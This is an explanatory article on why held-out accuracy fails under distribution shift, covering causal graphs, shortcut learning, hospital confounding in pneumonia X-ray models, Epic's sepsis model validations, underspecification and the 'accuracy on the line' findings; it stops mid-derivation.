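# Causal Inference in Machine Learning as a Response to the Failure of Held-Out Accuracy under Distribution Shift

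## What does accuracy on held-out data measure?

Supervised machine learning fits a program, called a model, to past examples so that it can predict something unknown about new ones, such as whether a patient has lung disease given the patient's habits and symptoms. The model receives inputs, written $X$, and predicts a target or label, written $Y$. Developers judge a model by its held-out accuracy, which is its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. This is a sound estimate of how the model will do in use if the data there come from the same distribution as the examples. Often the distribution is different, for example because a hospital has replaced its scanners, the mix of patients has changed with the season, or a firm has sold its model in a country other than the one where it was trained.

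Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something, rather than which things tend to occur together. Epidemiologists and economists use it to estimate the effects of drugs and policies. Since about 2011, some machine-learning researchers have borrowed its ideas to find predictors that keep working when the data change. The label "causal machine learning" covers both this work and the use of machine learning to estimate treatment effects, though the two have little in common besides vocabulary.

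### The split and the assumption behind it

Developers usually split labelled examples at random into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose its settings, and a test set to measure the result. They separate the sets because a model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. The *Generalization in Classification* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out that a model that only memorises may have to guess on new examples. The public benchmarks used to rank machine-learning methods also rely on this split. Hardt (2026) notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians traditionally wanted test sets locked in a vault, while machine-learning practitioners shared them freely.

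The quantity that everyone is after is the risk. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ of inputs and labels:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(Y, f(X))]$$

With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate and $1 - R(f)$ is the true accuracy. Nobody can compute this, since it would require having seen all possible patients, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. A developer can instead compute the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$, which is the average loss over the $n$ available examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches a family of candidate models for one that makes this average small on the training set. In practice, the search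 uses a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, because the number of errors gives almost no hint about which way to adjust the model.

All of this assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. Examples are not independent when one outcome influences the next input. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives the example of a trader whose next stock of interest depends on how the last prediction turned out. Examples stop being identically distributed when conditions in the world change. *Machine Learning* (Cho, 2025), a later set of course notes, calls the idea that future examples will follow the training distribution "certainly not true in reality" but a reasonable starting point.

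Splitting a dataset at random more or less guarantees that the training and test sets follow the same distribution, but not that later data will. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) call accuracy on the test set in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on data from another setting out-of-distribution accuracy.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

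If the assumption holds, the guarantee is strong. For a model that the developer fixed before looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the measured error misses the true error by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$. For 10,000 fresh test examples, this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that scores 92% on them has, at 95% confidence, a true accuracy between 90.6% and 93.4%. The bound uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so it holds for any distribution and any model, from a straight line to a giant neural network. It is slightly wider than the usual normal approximation, which gives a margin of about one point for the same 10,000 examples. Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the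 square root of the sample size, so a million examples would reduce it to 0.14 points.

Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee, but only modestly if the candidate models are fixed in advance. Replacing $\ln(40)$ with $\ln(40{,}000)$ is enough to cover 1,000 such models at once, and it widens the margin at 10,000 examples from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The effect is less clear when developers design each new model after seeing how the last one scored, which can in theory leak the whole test set. Dive into Deep Learning treats this as the more serious worry.

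The more basic limit is in the definition of $R$. It is an average over $P$, the distribution that supplied the test examples. A larger test set fixes that average more tightly and carries no information about the average over some other distribution $Q$. Cho proves the point with an extreme case. Let $Y$ take two values, keep the inputs exactly as they were, and reverse the labels, so that $Q(Y \mid X) = 1 - P(Y \mid X)$. Then for any classifier $f$,

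$$\text{accuracy}_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_X\,[1 - P(f(X) \mid X)] = 1 - \text{accuracy}_P(f)$$

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". A model that scored 92% before the switch would score 8% after it, and any change that raised its accuracy on the old data would lower its accuracy on the new data. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so nobody could detect the switch without new labels.

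No one expects this to happen, but the example shows that any promise about new data needs an assumption about how they differ from the old. One option is to assume that $Q$ lies within some radius of $P$ and prepare for the worst distribution within it. Cho objects that it is often unclear which distance measure to use or how large to make the radius, since the problem itself determines neither. The alternative is to specify which part of the data-generating process has changed and which parts have stayed the same.

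### Kinds of distribution shift

An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Environments can differ greatly even when the task has the same name. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. A rule that calls every mass malignant would be 99.6% accurate on the iCAD cases and 26% accurate at Emory.

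Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ in training and in use. The standard kinds come from the two ways of factorising that joint distribution, both of which are always valid:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients smoke. A certain lung disease affects 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, so 11% of the patients have it. Of people with the disease, 80% cough, compared with 5% of people without it. The developers then take their model to a second clinic, where only 10% of patients smoke and nothing else is different.

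If the model predicts disease from smoking, this is **covariate shift**, because the mix of smokers and non-smokers, $P(X)$, changes but the chance of disease given smoking status, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. A smoker still has a 20% chance of disease and a non-smoker 2%, so the model's probabilities remain right for each patient.

If the model predicts disease from cough, the same event is **label shift**, in which $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. Sick people cough as often as before, but the share of people who are sick falls from 11% to 3.8%. By Bayes' rule, a coughing patient's chance of having the disease is 66% at the first clinic and 39% at the second, but the old model still outputs 66%. Cho describes the same error in a COVID-19 model trained in the winter of 2021, when infection was rampant, and used in the winter of 2024.

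A rule's accuracy can rise even as the rule becomes less useful. The rule "disease if the patient coughs" is right for 93.4% of patients at the first clinic and 94.4% at the second. But declaring everyone healthy would be right for 96.2% of patients at the second clinic, so the cough rule, which was useful at the first clinic, is less accurate there than assuming that no one has the disease.

**Concept shift** is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ that occurs because the labels have come to mean something else or because a different mechanism now connects inputs to labels. If a medical body lowers the threshold for diagnosing the disease, patients with the same habits and cough will count as sick more often. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the version caused by inconsistent labelling "annotation shift" and see no clear solution to it without explicit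 assumptions about how the labelling changed, so someone may have to relabel the data.

Usage of "concept shift" varies. Zhang and colleagues apply it to any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which would include the coughing patients at the second clinic. The three kinds also do not cover every shift. For example, a new scanner alters the images even when the patients have not changed, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift.

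### A small causal graph

Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the target, and label shift when the target causes the inputs. To say which of these holds one needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For the clinic it is

smoking → disease → cough

A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable, which computes its value from the variables that point to it and some independent noise $\varepsilon$:

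- smoking $\leftarrow \varepsilon_1$
- disease $\leftarrow f(\text{smoking}, \varepsilon_2)$
- cough $\leftarrow g(\text{disease}, \varepsilon_3)$

The arrows in these rules are assignments and work in one direction only. The variables that directly affect the target are its causal parents. Here the target is disease, and its only causal parent is smoking. Cough is an anti-causal feature, meaning an input that is an effect of the target.

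An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. For example, $do(\text{cough} = \text{no})$ means suppressing every cough, perhaps with medicine. At the first clinic, a patient who does not cough has a 2.5% chance of disease. But if the clinic gave everyone cough medicine, the share with disease would stay at 11%, because the medicine doesn't change any of the causes of coughing. By contrast, non-smokers have a 2% rate of disease, and in this model the rate would also be 2% if the clinic stopped everyone from ever smoking.

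That agreement between observing and intervening depends on there being no confounder, a variable that affects both smoking and disease. Cho gives the example of an unknown genetic mutation that affects both the affinity for nicotine and the incidence of lung cancer. With such a gene $G$ in the graph, the two quantities separate:

$$P(D \mid S{=}s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,P(D \mid s, g)$$

$$P(D \mid do(S{=}s)) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(D \mid s, g)$$

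The first averages over the genes of smokers, and the second over the genes of the whole population. Deciding whether to discourage smoking requires the second, while the first is the right quantity for predicting disease among patients like those in the data. Dockès and colleagues warn against confusing the two problems. When they predicted who smokes among participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, removing the effect of age from the inputs made the predictions worse in every configuration they tried, including those where the age distribution shifted.

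The way people are selected for a dataset can also create associations that the population lacks. Suppose a study enrols everyone who smokes and everyone who has the lung disease. Among its participants, 20% of the smokers are sick, as before, but so are all of the non-smokers, because non-smokers were enrolled only if they had the disease. A model trained on this study would treat not smoking as a sure sign of disease, and it would be right about every non-smoker in the study's held-out data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a real start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, and its held-out accuracy would have correctly measured how well it told students from elderly patients.

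The direction of a causal arrow is sometimes obvious and sometimes depends on details. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not have changed a biopsy result, so a model that predicts the result from the photograph is predicting a cause from its effect. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict by eye, "benign" or "suspicious", the edit could have changed it, so the image is the cause, even though both models might use the same photographs.

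The clinic's data alone cannot show whether disease causes cough or cough causes disease. Consider a reversed model in which 13.25% of patients, chosen at random, have a cough, and coughing raises the probability of disease from 2.5% to 66.4%. Up to rounding, this model reproduces the clinic's table of cough and disease, and Bayes' rule ensures that such a reversed model always exists. It implies the same $P(Y \mid X)$ as the original, and every predictor has the same expected accuracy under both models, so no test set from this clinic, of any size, could distinguish them. But the models imply different effects for the cough medicine, which leaves the rate of disease at 11% under the original model and cuts it to 2.5% under the reversed one.

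## Why do models that test well fail in use?

The model that predicts disease from cough would fail if the clinic gave everyone cough medicine, and no held-out test on the clinic's earlier data could have revealed this. Empirical risk minimization uses any association that lowers the average training error, whether or not it would hold in another hospital or year, and the held-out examples contain the same associations.

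### Cows, camels and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. The usual example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In Lopez-Paz's version (*Against All Likelihood*, 2026), most training photographs show cows on green grassland or camels on beige beaches. The trained model calls green pictures cows and beige pictures camels, and memorises the few exceptions. It gets every new photograph of a cow on a beach wrong, but still scores 95% on held-out data if 95% of photographs have the usual background.

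An image classifier can test well and still fail in new places, partly because the background changes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image tagger that labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper then measured the effect with automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, which photograph the same species against different backgrounds. A network trained on images from ten locations misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others. Cropping each image to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the background accounted for many of the mistakes, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two groups,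 so it probably does not explain the gap.

Whether training settles on a shortcut depends on how reliable the alternative is. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyzes a model with two yes-or-no clues, one equally reliable everywhere and the other not, which can be thought of as an animal's shape and the background of the photograph. If shape always gives the right answer, a model trained in the ordinary way with a penalty on large weights puts some weight on the background but still classifies every photograph correctly. In one of Li's simulations, shape is right 77.5% of the time and the background 90%. The trained model then follows the background alone, because it uses the more reliable clue whenever the two disagree.

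Relying on the background may do no harm. In a new place where the background is right 85% of the time, a model that relies on it still does better than one that relies on shape. Where the background is right only 35% of the time, the same model does worse than a coin toss. The training data are the same in both cases, so finding a shortcut in them is not enough to predict failure without also knowing something about where the model will be used.

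### A model that recognises the hospital

Medical datasets often pool scans from hospitals with different rates of disease. The hospital is then a confounder, because it affects both how a scan looks and how likely the patient is to be ill.

Studies of medical models usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, rather than accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

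Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 scans each, and 30% of the patients at the first and 2% at the second have the disease. A rule gives every scan from the first hospital a high score and every scan from the second a low one, and ignores everything else. Of the 320 sick patients, 300 get the high score, or 93.75%. Of the 1,680 healthy patients, 700 get it, or 41.7%. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is

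$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.9375 - 0.4167) \approx 0.76$$

The rule gives every patient in the same hospital the same score, so its AUC within each hospital is 0.5. It has learned nothing about the disease, but it would still get a respectable result on a random split of the pooled data.

Recognising the hospital can also inflate the test scores of a model that does detect disease. A model with an AUC of 0.75 within each of two hospitals can have a pooled AUC of 0.87 if it ranks every scan from the first hospital above every scan from the second.

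Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real chest X-rays. They trained a neural network on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The network's AUC was 0.931 on pooled held-out scans but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It was 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the pooled set.

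A second network, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in disease rates was responsible by drawing cohorts of 20,000 patients. Each cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

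| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out scans | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced cohort produced the worst held-out result and the best result in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. Even so, the gap between the two columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

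A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at a new hospital. Scans of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well wherever doctors treat the condition the same way, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

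### A different definition of sepsis

The labels can change as well as the inputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

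*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that doctors had begun treatment. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the official one and discarded scores that came after a clinician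 had acted.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a new definition, and we cannot tell from the Michigan study alone how much each contributed. But other hospitals also got disappointing results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs in individual validations have ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The mix of patients also seems to matter. Researchers who compared nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, as the University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability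 to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Definitions also change over time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. It also notes that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

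In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

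The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its figure was fairly accurate in this case. But the alert threshold did not transfer between sites. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. Even with a separate threshold for each site, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

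### Who gets into the data

A dataset contains only people someone chose to examine. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. This difference is probably one reason the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, although the Mount Sinai labels also included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

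Zech and colleagues also trained a model on the Mount Sinai data alone. Its AUC was 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, a difference that could be due to chance. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a hospital has to act on individual alerts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 48% of the scans the model flagged at Mount Sinai were positive. To catch the same share in Indiana, it had to flag about nine scans in ten, and only 1.1% of those were positive, only slightly more than in a random selection of Indiana scans.

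Butler and colleagues describe the same risk for a model trained in hospitals and then used in general practice. Hospital patients are usually sicker, and many were sent there by a general practitioner who judged that they needed hospital care, so the training data leave out the people who were sent home.

Patients can also change within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022.

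### Predictions that change outcomes

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes later used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis under ordinary care. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 cases. The records now show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the share of correct alerts appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though the model is as accurate as before. A new model trained on these records would learn that such patients are at fairly low risk. If the hospital used it to decide whom to treat, some of these patients would lose the early treatment that had kept them well.

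The opposite bias is also possible. In the 2026 validation of Epic's model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and give the antibiotics, so that a patient with organ damage would then be recorded as having sepsis. The new model's alerts were live at all four health systems during the study.

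Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates at every site stayed similar to those in earlier years, which is some evidence against a large effect. It is not conclusive, because prevented cases and extra recorded cases could cancel out, and the hospitals had already been acting on alerts from the older version.

### Equal scores, different models

In many of these cases the training data favour the wrong rule. If the background predicts the label better than the animal's shape does, any model that makes the best use of the data will rely on the background, and every well-trained model will fail in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls this a structural failure and argues that it does not explain every case, because models trained in the same way often fail differently.

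One explanation is underspecification. A training procedure can produce many models with nearly the same held-out accuracy, without a basis for choosing among them. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were larger and always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, while the moons appeared in the other two. The network could classify the pictures by shape, size or position, and a held-out set with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. It had used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

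D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in full-sized systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on deliberately altered data. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

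A developer could not have avoided the bad copies by picking the one with the best held-out score. Among the 50 networks, that score had no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images, although the two tend to rise together across models of very different quality. The pattern also appeared in a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type.

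To remove a structural shortcut, a developer usually has to give up some held-out accuracy. When the problem is underspecification instead, a better model with the same held-out accuracy may already exist, but finding it takes either a stress test or outside knowledge about the problem.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Developers often respond to a weak model by collecting more data, but more examples from the same source still describe only that source.

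Underspecification can persist with any amount of data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, in which infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 10% a day fits both $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ equally well. In the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. More accurate counts from the early weeks would give a more precise growth rate but would not reduce the uncertainty about the peak.

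With a structural shortcut, more data can make matters worse. Suppose training simply picks whichever of Li's two clues made fewer errors on $n$ examples. Li shows that it picks the unreliable clue with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$$

where $\Delta$ is twice the difference between the clues' accuracies in the training data. In the example with 90% and 77.5%, $\Delta$ is 0.25. The bound is 54% for 100 examples and 99% for 600. A small sample leaves some chance of choosing shape by luck, and a large one removes it.

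Beery and colleagues trained their wildlife camera network on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from the ten training locations. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively, so the second doubling of the data added only 0.4 percentage points. They estimated that the network would need 10,000 training examples of a species to match, at new locations, the error rate it reached with 500 examples at familiar ones.

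More data of the same kind would not fix the other mechanisms either. Training on another million records with sepsis labels from billing codes would make a model better at predicting billing, and more scans of unstable inpatients would provide little information about outpatients. If a hospital acts on its model's alerts, its records contain the effects of those alerts, however many records it collects.

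Data from additional environments can reveal which associations differ between them, but the benefit is not automatic. In Indiana, the network that Zech and colleagues trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained on one hospital each, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Pooling may well have produced a better model, but it also produced the most misleading held-out score, 0.931, because the random split put data from both hospitals in both the training and test sets.

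## How closely does accuracy on new data follow held-out accuracy?

Most of the held-out scores in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study overstated accuracy on new data. Ranking the five artificial cohorts by held-out score also gave exactly the reverse of their ranking in Indiana. These are separate problems that matter to different people.

In tests on image data, models' held-out accuracy has usually differed from their accuracy on new data, but the two measures have usually ranked the models in the same order. The ranking is enough for choosing among models, but a developer deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs to know its actual accuracy on new data. Researchers disagree about how far the finding about ranking extends.

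### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the steps behind the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar upload period. They then gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the original instructions for picking out images of each class. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

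Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both ImageNet test sets, and AlexNet, an influential early network, ranked 64th on both. The top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but they were only 0.4 points apart on the old test set, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

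Chance cannot explain a drop of 11 points, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, which is evidence against another explanation, that developers had tuned their models to the test set by reusing it for years. If reuse were the cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues note that reuse could still account for a similar drop in every model.

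The remaining possibility is a difference between the images. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed incorrect images from all of them.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
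|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning therefore changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed since AlexNet.

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so they should have been no easier than the matched set, and the drop in accuracy on that set still needs an explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Only about ten workers judged each image, so a high score was partly luck. If most candidates in a pool are poor, an image that nine out of ten workers select is more likely to be a mediocre one that scored well by chance. Matching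 the measured scores therefore produced a set of images that were less recognisable than the originals. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues were left with 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Model rankings have also stayed similar under larger changes of dataset. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two newer alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which accuracies fell sharply but rankings were stable. For ImageNot, researchers retrained six well-known types of model on the new images and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. Because the models were retrained, this result is evidence about which methods are better, not about whether a particular trained model will keep its rank in a new environment.

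### Why the drops are so regular

The drops can look less regular in percentage points than they were. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. But the stronger model started with few errors, and its error rate almost tripled. To compare such cases, statisticians often use the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, which stretches the ends of the scale. On the probit scale, both CIFAR-10 models fell by 0.45, and ImageNet models that started at 35%, 57%, 78% and 83% fell by between 0.31 and 0.36.

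Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce this pattern, as an illustration rather than a proven explanation. Each image has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v^2$. Each classifier has a skill $s$, and it gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s - m}{\sqrt{1 + v^2}}$$

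A new test set has its own $m$ and $v$, but a classifier's accuracy on it, measured on the probit scale, is still a linear function of skill. Plotting classifiers' probit accuracies on one test set against those on the other therefore gives a straight line. If only the average difficulty rises, every classifier's probit accuracy falls by the same amount.

The model assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers. But a cow on a beach is difficult for a classifier that relies on the background and easy for one that relies on shape, so the argument doesn't cover shortcuts.

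### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its held-out accuracy, both on the probit scale. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation the line accounts for.

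| Training data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A replication, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, from ImageNet photographs | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
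| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The line was usually below the diagonal, so accuracy was lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples moved it along the line. More data from the same source therefore raised out-of-distribution accuracy, but only by as much as the gain in held-out accuracy implied. Pretraining on a different dataset moved models to a different line in some cases but not all.

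One clear exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, where models predict whether an image contains tumour tissue. Among models with a held-out accuracy of 95%, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, and training on heavily altered copies of the images only reduced it.

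Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, which probably accounts for much of the shift. Miller and colleagues suggest that similarity between images may add to the scatter, because many images come from the same slide and so provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. When the researchers simulated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, the results became more scattered.

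### A Gaussian account of the line

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simplified setting. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Given the label, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, so its accuracy satisfies

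$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In the new environment the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

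Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 97.7% held-out accuracy gets 91.9% in the new environment, and one with 84.1% gets 75.8%.

The last term is small because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

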